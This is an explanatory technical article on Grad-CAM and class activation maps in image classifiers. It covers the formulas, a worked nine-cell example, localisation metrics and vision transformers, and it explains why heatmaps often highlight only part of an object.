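# Grad-CAM heatmaps: why they often highlight only part of the object a classifier names

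## What a classifier's heatmap is and what it is compared with

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, shows which regions of an image support a given class in a classifier's output. It produces a heatmap, a coarse grid of values that software stretches over the image, usually with red for strong support and blue for little or none. The red area often covers only part of the object. For example, a classifier may correctly name a dog's breed while the heatmap is red only over the head. The body, legs and tail stay blue, although anyone asked to outline the dog would include them.

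The pattern already appears in the example images of *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015), which introduced class activation mapping (CAM), the method that Grad-CAM generalises. The map highlights the animal's head for the classes briard (a sheepdog) and hen, the plates for barbell, and the bell for bell cote, a small structure on a roof that houses a bell. Ten years later, Cai and Abhayaratne (2025) still begin *Region-CAM* with the complaint that conventional CAM methods highlight only the most discriminative regions and often miss the rest of the object. A discriminative part here is one whose appearance separates its class from the other classes in the training data, as the face probably does for a dog breed.

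### From pixels to a class score

The classifiers discussed here are convolutional neural networks, which are stacks of layers. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small array of learned numbers. A filter slides across the layer's input and computes a weighted sum of the values it covers at each position. Most networks then replace negative sums with zero. Each filter and its output make up one channel, and the grid of results is the channel's feature map. Each position in the grid is a cell, and the number in it is an activation, which measures how strongly the filter's pattern is present there. The next layer takes all of these feature maps as its input, so its filters respond to combinations of the patterns detected by the previous layer.

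Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, studied a network that takes a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. The first layer has 96 filters of 7 × 7 pixels that move two pixels at a time. After pooling, which here keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, its feature maps measure 55 × 55 cells. The fifth and last convolutional layer produces 256 feature maps of 6 × 6 cells. To find out what the channels respond to, Zeiler and Fergus traced the strongest activations back to the pixels that caused them. The second layer responded to corners and edges, the third to textures such as mesh, and the fourth to more class-specific features such as dog faces and birds' legs. The fifth responded to whole objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs, but one of its channels responded to the grass behind the objects.

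Deeper channels thus correspond more closely to things a person would name, but their grids are coarser. Many later networks end in a 7 × 7 grid. For a 224-pixel image, each of the 49 cells corresponds to a square of 32 × 32 pixels, and a dog's head may take up four of them. The actual precision is lower still, because filters in higher layers draw on larger regions of the original image, as Lin, Chen and Yan (2013) point out in *Network In Network*. A cell's activation can depend on pixels well outside its square.

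In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) read the heatmap from such a coarse layer because they expect the last convolutional layers to offer the best compromise between meaning and spatial detail. Earlier layers have finer grids, but their channels respond to edges and textures that many classes share. Fully connected layers, which follow the convolutional ones in many older networks, lose the spatial arrangement because every output depends on every cell.

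The network still has to turn its feature maps into an answer. Lin and colleagues proposed doing this without fully connected layers, using global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its mean. Pooling has no parameters to learn, so it cannot itself overfit. It also sums over position, which makes the result more robust when an object shifts within the frame but discards information about where and how widely a channel responds. Suppose one channel on a 7 × 7 grid responds to dog faces. Its mean is 1 whether the activation is 9.8 in five cells and 0 in the other 44, or 1 in all 49 cells, so the final layer receives the same number in both cases.

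In the original design of Lin and colleagues, each class had its own feature map, whose mean went straight to the output. The networks of Zhou and colleagues have a layer of learned weights between the means and the output. For each class, this layer multiplies every channel's mean by a weight and adds up the products. The sum is the class score, also called the logit. Finally, softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. For example, three classes with scores of 5, 3 and 1 get probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. A class's probability can therefore rise even if its own score stays the same, because another class's score fell. CAM and Grad-CAM both use the score before softmax.

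Training adjusts all the filters and weights until the right class tends to get the highest probability. The labels give the class of each image but not where the object is in it.

### From CAM to Grad-CAM

The class score is a weighted sum of the feature maps' means, so CAM applies the same weights to the maps cell by cell, before any averaging. This gives a grid with one value per cell, and those values together make up the class score. Each heatmap is for one class. For a single photograph of a domed building, Zhou and colleagues drew maps for the five classes the network scored highest. The map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part, and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part.

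The observation only helps where global average pooling comes directly before the final layer. For other networks, Zhou and colleagues had to replace the last layers and retrain, which in most cases lowered classification accuracy by one or two percentage points. In 2016 Selvaraju and colleagues removed that restriction by taking the channel weights from gradients, so the method works on existing convolutional networks without changes. On a network built the way CAM requires, Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM.

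Many variants of both methods have since been developed. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers that propose or analyse a CAM-style method, and calls the family one of the most widely used in visual explanation. These methods are also common in medical imaging. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) counted 76 uses of an explanation method across 61 studies, of which 36 were Grad-CAM. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging* (Bhati, Nahata and colleagues, 2026) found that Grad-CAM and its variants were the most common choice among 32 studies of volumetric scans such as CT and MRI.

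### Measuring a heatmap against an outline

A heatmap made to explain a classifier's decision also gives some information about where the object is, and researchers soon began using heatmaps to locate objects. Outlining an object by hand takes far more work than naming it. Weakly supervised localisation tries to avoid that work by finding an object's position with a model trained only on image-level class labels. The aim, according to *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020), is to cover the full extent of the object, so a heatmap that highlights only an animal's head counts as a failure.

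Researchers compare the heatmap with a human mask or a bounding box. A human mask is the set of pixels that a person marked as belonging to the object. A bounding box takes less work to draw. It is an upright rectangle that fits tightly around the object, so for a standing dog it also includes the floor between the legs. A heatmap has no outline, so the researcher chooses a threshold and treats the part of the map above it as the highlighted region. Zhou and colleagues set the threshold at 20% of the map's maximum, and Selvaraju and colleagues set it at 15%. Where the dataset has only boxes, both teams drew a box around the largest connected piece of the highlighted region and compared it with the dataset's box.

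Three numbers describe how well the highlighted region and the human mask agree:

- Precision is the share of the highlighted region that lies inside the mask.
- Coverage is the share of the mask that the highlighted region includes. The technical literature calls it recall.
- IoU, intersection over union, is the area the two share divided by the area they cover together.

For example, a dog's mask might have 100 pixels and the highlighted region 20, all of them on the dog's head. Every highlighted pixel is on the dog, so precision is 20/20 = 1. The region includes 20 of the dog's 100 pixels, so coverage is 0.2. The region and the mask share 20 pixels and together cover 100, so IoU is also 0.2. IoU equals coverage whenever the highlighted region lies wholly inside the mask.

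IoU alone does not distinguish a map that is too small from one that is too large. A 500-pixel region that contains the entire dog and 400 pixels of lawn has an IoU of 0.2, the same as the smaller map, but it has full coverage and a precision of 0.2.

On a dataset of 200 bird species, Zhou and colleagues counted a bird as located when the predicted box and the human one reached an IoU of 0.5. Their network located the bird in 41.0% of images, against 5.5% by chance. A predicted box that lies inside the human one reaches 0.5 only if it fills at least half of it, which a box around a bird's head will seldom do. But some of the misses may instead be boxes that were too large or in the wrong place. Cai and Abhayaratne used pixel masks instead of boxes and report a mean IoU of 46.51% for the original CAM on the training images of PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of annotated photographs. They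 write that existing CAM-based methods highlight large objects incompletely and include too much background around small ones.

After CAM, many researchers tried to make the highlighted region larger. Some methods hide random patches of the training images, while others erase the most discriminative part during training so that the network has to learn from the rest. In 2020, Choe and colleagues compared five such methods with plain CAM, allowing each the same number of annotated images for tuning, and found no major improvement. Much of the progress reported earlier came from differences in how much annotation each team had used to choose its settings, including the threshold.

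### Three questions about one heatmap

Low coverage alone does not show that the network recognised the dog by its head and ignored the rest. This is because comparing a heatmap with a mask mixes three questions: where the object is, which evidence the model used, and which part of that evidence the map displays.

The human mask answers only the question about the object's position. It would be the same if the network had never existed.

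A model used part of an image if its output depends on that part, and the direct way to test this is to change the image. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph of a Pomeranian dog with a ball and recorded the network's output for each position. The top answer remained "pomeranian" for most positions. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of that class dropped sharply, and if the ball was still in view, the top answer became "tennis ball". The experiment showed, without a CAM-type heatmap, that this network's output for this photograph depended on the dog's face.

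A map can also highlight something other than what the model relied on most. In another photograph from the same experiment, the channel with the strongest response in the last convolutional layer had picked up the lettering on a car, yet the class probability fell most when the square covered the wheel. A map of that channel alone would have shown correctly where it responded but misled readers about the classification. CAM and Grad-CAM make this mistake less likely by combining all the channels of a layer. They still compute the map on a coarse grid, and the threshold then removes weak values.

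So a map that covers only the head can come about in two ways. Perhaps the network used evidence from the head alone. The map is then faithful, meaning that it shows what the output depended on, and the gap between map and mask reflects how the network recognises dogs. Or the network used the head and the coat, and only the head made it into the highlighted region. That second possibility is a real one: when Zhou and colleagues ranked the channels that carry most weight for the class Lakeland terrier, they found detectors for dog faces and also for body fur. Coverage could be 0.2 in either case, and the two heatmaps could look identical. (Both things can also happen at once.)

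The evidence for a class can also lie outside the object. Choe and colleagues give the example of ducks. Photographs of ducks show water more often than they show the birds' feet, so a patch of water may be better evidence for "duck" than a patch of foot. If a network had learned to use water as evidence, a faithful map would have red areas outside the mask, which would lower the map's precision.

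In recent reviews, Eshghi and colleagues warn against conflating localisation with faithfulness, since a map can overlap the object even when the model relied on the background, and Bhati and colleagues make the same point about anatomical masks. But none of the 61 dental studies that Al-Hammad and colleagues examined tested whether the explanations were faithful to the model. Fifty-six checked in some way whether the explanations fell in a plausible place, mostly by eye, and six made a formal comparison with annotated regions.

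## How Grad-CAM computes a map for one class

Grad-CAM needs a trained network, an image and a class. The class is usually the one with the highest score, but the user can choose any class the network was trained to recognize.

### From the class score to the heatmap

Grad-CAM starts with an ordinary forward pass of the image through the network, which produces the feature maps of every layer and a score for each class. The software stores the feature maps of one layer, normally the last convolutional one. Let $A_{ij}^k$ be the activation in row $i$ and column $j$ of channel $k$, and let $y^c$ be the score of class $c$ before softmax.

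A backward pass then computes the gradient $\partial y^c / \partial A_{ij}^k$ for every cell of every stored feature map. This is the rate at which the class score would change if that one activation rose slightly and the others in the layer stayed fixed. With a gradient of 0.5, raising the activation by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.005. The pass runs from the output back to the chosen layer. Selvaraju and colleagues start it with a 1 for the chosen class and a 0 for all others, so the other scores don't affect the gradients. The method needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass, which they estimate takes roughly a tenth of the computation, or less, of covering patches of the image one after another.

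A layer with 512 channels of 14 × 14 cells has about 100,000 such gradients. Grad-CAM reduces them to one number per channel by averaging over the $Z$ cells of the grid:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\,\left(\partial y^c / \partial A_{ij}^k\right)}{Z}$$

Selvaraju and colleagues describe this value, the channel weight, as a partial linearisation of the rest of the network. Grad-CAM treats everything after the chosen layer as a weighted sum, which is exact for some networks and an approximation for others.

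The next step multiplies each feature map by its channel weight, adds up the results cell by cell, and applies a ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

$$L_{ij}^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A_{ij}^k\right)$$

Selvaraju and colleagues include the ReLU to show only evidence for the class. They expect cells with a negative sum to belong mostly to other objects in the picture. To check this, they ran the method with and without the ReLU on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs used to train many classifiers. They counted an image as an error if the network's first answer or the box drawn from its heatmap was wrong. The error rate was 59.65% with the ReLU and 74.98% without it. Replacing the average gradient in each channel with the largest one barely changed the error (59.96%). Both comparisons test how well the map locates the object, so they do not show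 that the negative cells were unimportant to the network's decision.

The result is a grid the same size as the feature maps, for example 7 × 7 or 14 × 14. The software then scales its values to the range from 0 to 1. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to subtract the map's minimum and divide by the difference between its maximum and minimum. The ReLU often leaves at least one cell at zero, in which case this is the same as dividing by the maximum. Interpolation then enlarges the grid to the size of the image, which makes the map look smoother but adds no detail.

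### An example with nine cells

For example, a dog might fill six cells of a 3 × 3 grid. The head is in (1,1), the cell in row 1 and column 1. The trunk fills the middle row, and the legs are in (3,1) and (3,3). The layer has two channels. The "head" channel responds strongly to the head and slightly to the cell below it. The "fur" channel responds to fur and is active in all six cells. For the class "dog", the head channel has a weight of 1.0 and the fur channel has a weight of 0.2.

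| Cell | "Head" channel | "Fur" channel | Weighted sum | Share of total | Scaled value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) head | 9 | 2 | 9.4 | 69% | 1.00 |
| (2,1) trunk | 1 | 4 | 1.8 | 13% | 0.19 |
| (2,2) trunk | 0 | 4 | 0.8 | 6% | 0.09 |
| (2,3) trunk | 0 | 4 | 0.8 | 6% | 0.09 |
| (3,1) leg | 0 | 2 | 0.4 | 3% | 0.04 |
| (3,3) leg | 0 | 2 | 0.4 | 3% | 0.04 |

The other three cells are zero in both channels, so they are also zero in the map. The weighted sums total 13.6, and the head cell accounts for 9.4 of that, or 69%.

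The fur channel contributes 0.2 × 18 = 3.6, more than a quarter of that total. But its contribution is spread over six cells, while the head channel has nine tenths of its activation in one cell. On the usual colour scale the head is red, and the legs and most of the trunk are almost as blue as the empty background. A threshold at 20% of the maximum would remove everything except the head. The fur was part of the evidence, but its values in the map are too low to notice, so a viewer could easily conclude that the network recognised the dog by its head alone.

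### CAM as a special case

In a network that ends in global average pooling and a single layer of weights, the map has an exact relation to the class score. Let $w_k^c$ be the learned weight that connects the mean of channel $k$ to class $c$. The score is then

$$y^c = \sum_k w_k^c \,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k$$

The first expression averages each channel before applying the weights, as the network does. Since all of this is addition and multiplication by constants, the two sums can change places. The second expression combines the channels within each cell first and averages over the cells afterwards. Its inner sum is the class activation map:

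$$M_{ij}^c = \sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k$$

In the example, the head channel has a mean of 10/9 and the fur channel a mean of 18/9, so the class score is 1.0 × 1.11 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.51. Averaging the map over its nine cells gives the same number, 13.6/9 = 1.51. So in a network of this type, 69% of the score for "dog" comes from the head cell. Many networks also add a constant, the bias, to each class score. Zhou and colleagues set it to zero because they found that it had little or no effect on classification. It would be the same for every cell anyway.

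Grad-CAM arrives at the same map through gradients. If one activation rises by a small amount, the mean of its channel rises by $1/Z$ of that amount, and the class score by $w_k^c/Z$ of it. The gradient is therefore the same in every cell of the channel, and averaging it changes nothing:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{w_k^c}{Z}$$

If 1.0 and 0.2 are the learned weights in the example, Grad-CAM's channel weights are 0.111 and 0.022. Every value in its map is one ninth of CAM's, so the head cell is 1.04 instead of 9.4. Scaling removes this factor, so the two heatmaps are identical.

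Selvaraju and colleagues equate the two weights in their main text and mention the factor in an appendix. Draelos and Carin (2020) give a clearer derivation in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. CAM's formula has no ReLU, so the derivation assumes that both maps go through the same ReLU and the same scaling. Draelos and Carin name the widely used ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet families as examples of this design. For these networks, Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer is the same as CAM, and their objection to averaging gradients applies only to networks that have different final layers.

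The same identity allows the final layer to be applied to each cell separately, which produces a score for every class in that cell. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, did this for several trained classifiers, using ImageNet images with bounding boxes. With a ResNet-50, 94.3% of the images had at least one cell overlapping the box in which the correct class scored highest. However, the correct class scored highest in only 33.7% of all the cells that overlapped a box.

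The network therefore scored most of the area inside a typical box higher for some other class than for the correct one. This suggests that evidence for a class is unevenly distributed over the object in real networks too, as in the nine-cell example. But the figure doesn't measure coverage, because a box also includes some background, and a cell that favours another class can still have a positive score for the correct one and so appear in its heatmap.

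### One image, several classes

For a given image and layer, all classes share the same feature maps, so their heatmaps differ only because their channel weights differ. If another class had a negative weight for the head channel, its map would leave out the head and could peak on the trunk.

Selvaraju and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a cat and a dog. The Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" highlights only the cat, and the map for "boxer", a breed of dog, highlights only the dog. They compared these maps with images from Guided Backpropagation, an older method that traces a class score back to individual pixels. Those images were much sharper than the Grad-CAM maps, but they looked nearly the same for both classes.

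The dome and palace maps of Zhou and colleagues show the same effect within a single building. A person asked to outline the palace would probably include its dome, but the "palace" map highlights the part below it. The effect is even clearer in a network that answers questions about pictures. Selvaraju and colleagues gave one a photograph of a fire hydrant with a red body and a yellow cap, and asked for the hydrant's colour. The map for the answer "red" highlighted the lower, red part, the map for "yellow" highlighted the cap, and the map for "yellow and red" highlighted the whole hydrant. How much of an object a map covers therefore depends on the chosen output as well as on the object.

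Computing the map from the class score before softmax, rather than from the probability, keeps the other classes' scores out of the gradient. A probability depends on every class's score, so its gradient combines the gradient of the chosen score with those of all the others, which enter with a minus sign. *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models*, a tutorial for the widely used pytorch_grad_cam library, points out that a map for "remote control" computed from the probability could therefore partly show what makes the picture look less like a cat.

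A map can therefore look convincing for a class the network has practically ruled out. Selvaraju and colleagues altered the photograph of the cat and the dog by adding noise too faint for a person to see but designed to mislead the network. The network then classified the image as "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999, and the probability of "boxer" fell from 0.40 to about 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They take this as a sign that the method is robust. It also means that the heatmap does not show whether the network would choose the class.

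Scaling also hides how weak the evidence was, because it gives the strongest cell of any map that is not entirely blank the value 1. The maximum before scaling does give some indication of the strength of the evidence. In another test, Selvaraju and colleagues drew maps for a network's five highest-scoring classes and rejected a class if the maximum of its map was below a threshold. They counted a success when they rejected a class absent from the picture, or when the strongest point of the map fell on an object of the right class. Grad-CAM succeeded in 70.58% of cases, against 60.30% for a competing method.

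A map for one class also does not show what separates that class from similar ones. Two dog breeds both have fur and four legs, and the channels for these features may well have positive weights for both. Finer-CAM, one of the variants that Eshghi and colleagues review, addresses this by replacing the class score with the difference between two scores, such as those for the breed in the picture and a similar breed. Under global average pooling, a feature that counts equally towards both breeds then cancels out. According to Eshghi and colleagues, Finer-CAM improved localisation on a dataset of bird species, but it works best when the second class closely resembles the first.

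### Choosing the layer

The formulas work for any convolutional layer, but Selvaraju and colleagues preferred the last one. To test this preference, they drew maps for "tiger cat" from layers at different depths of two networks, AlexNet and VGG-16. The maps became steadily worse towards the earlier layers, as they had expected.

The results were similar in a ResNet with 200 layers. Neighbouring layers mostly gave similar maps, with larger changes where the network shrinks its grid. Maps from the last group of layers located both the cat and the dog, but maps from earlier layers did not. These are judgements by eye on a handful of pictures, but they agree with the mathematics. The exact relation between map and score holds only at the layer directly before global average pooling. At earlier layers, more filters and ReLUs lie between the map and the score, so the gradient of a channel can differ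 from cell to cell.

The disadvantage of the last layer is its coarse grid. To get a finer grid, Zhou and colleagues removed the last convolutional layers of GoogLeNet, so that its final grid had 14 × 14 cells instead of 7 × 7, then added a new layer and trained the network further. The localisation error on ImageNet fell from 60.09% to 56.40%, even though the classification error rose from 31.9% to 35.0%. Zhou and colleagues credit the finer grid for the improvement, which is plausible, but the new layer and the extra training may also have contributed.

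Another variant, LayerCAM, changes the weighting but not the network. As Eshghi and colleagues describe it, LayerCAM weights each cell by its own positive gradient instead of using one average per channel. This makes maps from earlier layers usable, so a user can combine their finer detail with the class evidence from later layers. For ordinary Grad-CAM, the advice in pytorch_grad_cam is to use the last layer before the pooling or the classifier.

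### Vision transformers

Many current image classifiers are vision transformers (ViTs), which in their standard form have no convolutional feature maps. A ViT cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers. The tokens then pass through a series of blocks, where self-attention updates each token using information from all the others. The standard design also adds a class token, which belongs to no patch, and the classifier uses it to predict the image's class.

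To use Grad-CAM, researchers turn the tokens back into a grid. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) gives the numbers for ViT-B/16, a common model with patches of 16 × 16 pixels. A 224 × 224-pixel image yields 196 patches, which with the class token make 197 tokens of 768 numbers each. Researchers discard the class token and arrange the other 196 in a 14 × 14 grid, in the order of their patches. Each of the 768 positions in a token then serves as a channel with its own feature map.

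The rest follows the original method. *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays Using Deep Neural Network* (2025) describes the steps for a network that detects pneumonia. Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradient over the patch tokens, uses the averages to compute a weighted sum of the channels for each patch, and applies the ReLU. It then puts the values back into the grid and interpolates the grid to the size of the X-ray.

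Choosing a layer needs more care in a ViT than in a convolutional network. In a standard ViT, only the class token goes on to the final classification layer (Cheng, 2025). After the last self-attention step, the patch tokens can no longer influence the class score, so their gradients are zero, and so are the channel weights computed from them. The pneumonia study takes its activations from the last linear layer of the last block, which comes after that step. This can only produce a map if the classifier also uses the patch tokens, for example by averaging them. For a standard ViT, the pytorch_grad_cam recipe uses the output of the second-to-last block, where the patch tokens can still pass information to the class token through one more round of self-attention.

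Some transformers have no class token and apply global average pooling to their patch tokens. Karjauv points out that CAM applies directly to these models. The class score is again the average of the cells' scores, but self-attention has already mixed the tokens, so each cell also contains information from other parts of the image.

Karjauv's experiment with ImageNet boxes included Swin and MaxViT, two networks that use self-attention. For both, the correct class scored highest in at least one cell outside the box in about 90% of the images. When Karjauv covered the object, this fell to 35.8% for Swin and 37.9% for MaxViT. For a ResNet-50, it fell from 34.5% to 28.7%. Much of the apparent evidence in the two transformers' background cells therefore came from the object. A map from such a network can extend well beyond the object even if the network made little use of the background.

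Another difficulty is that Grad-CAM can be applied to a single vision transformer (ViT) in many ways. Wall and colleagues computed maps for a photograph of a soft-coated wheaten terrier that ViT-B/16 had classified correctly. They varied the block, the point within the block, and whether the channel weights came from the gradients of the patch tokens or of the class token, and they count well over 100 plausible versions. Some maps concentrated on the object, some highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost like the inverse of the object. Maps from the middle blocks often looked more plausible than those from the last block. So if a ViT heatmap covers only a dog's head, a map from a different block of the same network might highlight a different region.

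Readers can rarely check this because few papers fully describe the version they used. Wall and colleagues examined 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a related method to vision transformers. Of these, 101 cited only the original Grad-CAM paper or other methods designed for convolutional networks. Only 26 justified the transfer to transformers or cited earlier work that had explicitly made it.

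## Why training rewards evidence from only part of an object

In the nine-cell example, the head stood out partly because the head channel had five times the weight of the fur channel. Training sets these weights, and the usual explanation of partial heatmaps starts there. It has three premises:

1. The training loss depends on the image only through its pooled class scores, so it can be low however the evidence is spread over the object.
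2. Features that many classes share do not separate those classes, so training gives them little weight.
3. The map shows weighted features at the places where they occur.

If all three premises hold, the map will be strong on discriminative parts and weak on the rest of the object. The third restates the formula for the map, so only the first two could be wrong.

### What the loss rewards

For a photograph of class $c$, the usual loss is $-\log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability that softmax gives the correct class. In a network with global average pooling, the class score is the mean of the class activation map. The loss therefore responds to each of the map's $Z$ cells at the same rate:

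$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial M_{ij}^c} = \frac{p_c - 1}{Z}$$

Extra evidence lowers the loss by the same amount whether it comes from the dog's head, its tail or the lawn. This reduction shrinks as the network improves. On a 7 × 7 grid, the loss changes at a rate of about −0.010 per unit of evidence in each cell when the correct class has a probability of 0.5, and about −0.0002 when it has a probability of 0.99. A network that already recognises dogs almost perfectly by their heads therefore gains very little from also using their legs.

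*Threshold Matters in WSSS* (Lee, Kim and Shim, 2022) describes three maps that can all give the same score: one with high values on only the most discriminative part, one with moderate values over the whole object, and one with low values that extend beyond the object. (WSSS is weakly supervised semantic segmentation, the pixel-by-pixel counterpart of weakly supervised localisation.) So the first premise explains why a partial map is possible, but it also allows a complete one.

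Training favors features that distinguish one class from another, and these can occupy only part of the object. Suppose a network has to tell apart two dog breeds with the same fur. The loss changes with channel $k$'s weight for class $d$ at the rate $(p_d - t_d)F_k$, where $F_k$ is the channel's mean and $t_d$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for any other. Early in training, both breeds get a probability of about 0.5. If the fur channel has a mean of 2, a photograph of breed A gives a rate of (0.5 − 1) × 2 = −1 for breed A's fur weight, and a photograph of breed B gives 0.5 × 2 = +1. The two cancel, so the weight doesn't change. A channel that responds to breed A's face has a mean near zero in photographs of breed B. Its weight for breed A therefore grows, because photographs of breed A increase it and photographs of breed B take away almost nothing.

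The same formula applies to features that every class shares. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the rates for all classes add up to zero in every image. Plain gradient descent therefore raises a channel's weight for some classes by as much in total as it lowers it for the others. The channel's average weight over all classes stays at its starting value, which is usually close to zero. If a feature is equally common in every class, nothing in training pushes its weights away from that average.

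However, the loss does not require a feature's weights to average near zero across classes. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) points out that softmax ignores any constant added to all class scores. Raising one feature's weight by the same amount for every class would therefore leave every probability unchanged, but the heatmap would show that feature more strongly. In the nine-cell example, adding 1 to the fur channel's weight for every class raises the head cell from 9.4 to 11.4 and each leg cell from 0.4 to 2.4. The legs then reach 21% of the maximum, so a 20% threshold would highlight the entire dog.

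As a remedy, *Beyond Softmax* adds a second output branch with a sigmoid, a function that turns each class score into a separate probability, so the probabilities change when all the scores shift by the same amount. The original softmax branch stays frozen and predicts the class, while the heatmap uses positive scores from the new branch. But softmax cannot be the only cause of partial maps. PASCAL VOC images can contain several kinds of object, so classifiers for that dataset normally use sigmoids already, and their maps are partial too.

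Pooling may also favour small parts even when no other class shares them. *CAM Back Again* (Yasuki and Taki, 2024) explains that a channel's effect on the score depends on both its weight and the area where it is active, so training tends to give larger weights to channels that respond to small, important regions. Suppose two channels both reach an activation of 9, one in a single cell of a 3 × 3 grid and the other in all nine cells. Their means are 1 and 9, so they need weights of 1 and 1/9 to add the same amount to the score. The map then has a value of 10 in the cell where both are active and 1 in the other eight, although the two channels contributed equally to the score. In bird classifiers built on two recent designs, ConvNeXt and SLaK, Yasuki and Taki found that channels with larger active areas tended to have smaller weights.

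The argument also fits earlier findings, cited in *CREAM* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2022), that localisation accuracy gradually falls during training while classification accuracy rises. One would expect this if the network first learns to tell dogs from cars, which it can do from almost any part of a dog, and later has to tell similar breeds apart by small details. But localisation accuracy could also fall because the maps spread into the background.

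The argument explains something only if "discriminative" is defined independently of the map. In *Beyond Discriminative Regions*, Maruf, Daw and colleagues (2023) describe discriminative regions as the parts of an object that are crucial for a correct prediction, but formally define them as the part of the object where the CAM value is at least 0.25. By that definition, CAM highlights discriminative regions whatever the network does. Testing the argument requires changing the pooling, the loss, the images or the labels and checking whether the map changes as predicted.

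### Average pooling and maximum pooling

Zhou and colleagues expected average pooling to have nearly the opposite effect. They thought it encourages a network to find the full extent of an object, because low values pull the mean down and the mean is highest when the network responds to all of the discriminative parts. Maximum pooling keeps only the highest value in each feature map, so once one part gives a strong response, a weaker response elsewhere adds nothing. During training, average pooling sends a signal back to every cell in a feature map, while maximum pooling sends one only to the strongest cell.

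To test this, they trained GoogLeNet on ImageNet with each kind of pooling. The top-5 localisation error was 43.00% with average pooling and 45.26% with maximum pooling. An image counts as an error unless one of the network's five highest-scoring classes and the box drawn for that class are both correct.

The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is only 2.26 points. The two networks also had slightly different top-5 classification errors, 13.2% and 13.9%, which could account for almost a third of the gap. On the same measure, the version of GoogLeNet with a finer grid improved on the original by more than six points. The measure is also based on boxes, so it does not show how much of each object the two maps covered.

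Even a large difference would have been compatible with the standard argument. Zhou and colleagues claim that averaging favours using all the discriminative parts rather than just one. A dog's face and coat pattern may both be discriminative, while its legs look like those of other breeds and get little weight under either kind of pooling. The loss also does little to push the mean towards its maximum once the correct class is clearly ahead, because its gradient is then almost zero. Lee, Kim and Shim cite a milder view from earlier work, that maximum pooling underestimates the size of objects and average pooling sometimes overestimates it.

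### Weak evidence on the rest of the object

The network can still learn something about the rest of the object. Sun, Zhang and Barnes (2021), in *Inferring the Class Conditional Response Map for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, checked this on the training images of PASCAL VOC 2012 by counting every pixel with a map value above zero as highlighted. These pixels covered 84% of the object area in the human masks. In their pictures of sheep, for example, the heads had high values and the bodies had low ones, but most of the body was above zero.

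The rest of the object is usually present in the map, only faintly. The coverage figure is weaker evidence of what the network has learned, because a map with slightly positive values everywhere would have a coverage of 100%. Sun and colleagues call the activation "over-complete" and report no precision for it. Xu and colleagues compared the values inside and outside the object and found that the high values came from the most discriminative parts, such as a bird's head, while the low values came from both the bird's body and the background. A low positive value on the body may therefore be no more meaningful than one on the sky. It may even come from the head, if the head is close enough to affect that cell.

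Sun and colleagues ran a stronger test by hiding parts of the image from a classifier without retraining it. They computed a map, painted over the most strongly highlighted regions with the image's mean colour, and ran the same network on the altered image. They repeated this until almost nothing new appeared, then added the maps together. Separately, they cut the image into four pieces around the centre of the first map and computed a map for each piece. The original maps had a mean IoU of 48.0%. Repeated hiding raised it to 50.2%, cutting to 49.9%, and the two together to 52.2%. The classifier could therefore respond to parts of the object that its first map showed only weakly.

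Sun and colleagues believe that a highly discriminative part suppresses the response to other parts through negative weights in the earlier layers. That may happen, but the gain does not prove it. In the nine-cell example, hiding the head would reduce the head channel to zero. The highest value in the map would then be the trunk cells' 0.8, which rescaling would raise to 1. The trunk would go from blue to red with no change in the fur channel's response to it.

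Maruf and colleagues compared CAMs with saliency maps, which show how strongly the class score would react to a small change in each input pixel. In one photograph of a bird, the CAM was below their threshold over 71% of the bird, including most of the body, and the saliency map highlighted more than three quarters of that area. Across PASCAL VOC, saliency maps recovered 55.6% of the object area that CAM had left below the threshold, but they were noisier, with a precision of 45.9% against 56.1% for CAM. These results suggest that the dark area did influence the score. They don't show that the network recognised the body as a body, because a pixel on the bird's neck can affect the score by changing a cell centred on the head.

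### The information-bottleneck account

The second premise concerns features that several classes share, so it does not explain why a map would miss a feature that belongs to only one class. *Reducing Information Bottleneck for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2021) offers an explanation based on information theory.

The mutual information $I(X;T)$ measures how much knowing $T$ reduces one's uncertainty about $X$. Each layer of a network computes its output from the layer before, so information about the image $X$ can be lost on the way but never regained. If $T_1$ to $T_L$ are the outputs of successive layers and $\hat{Y}$ is the network's answer, then

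$$I(X;T_1) \ge I(X;T_2) \ge \dots \ge I(X;T_L) \ge I(X;\hat{Y})$$

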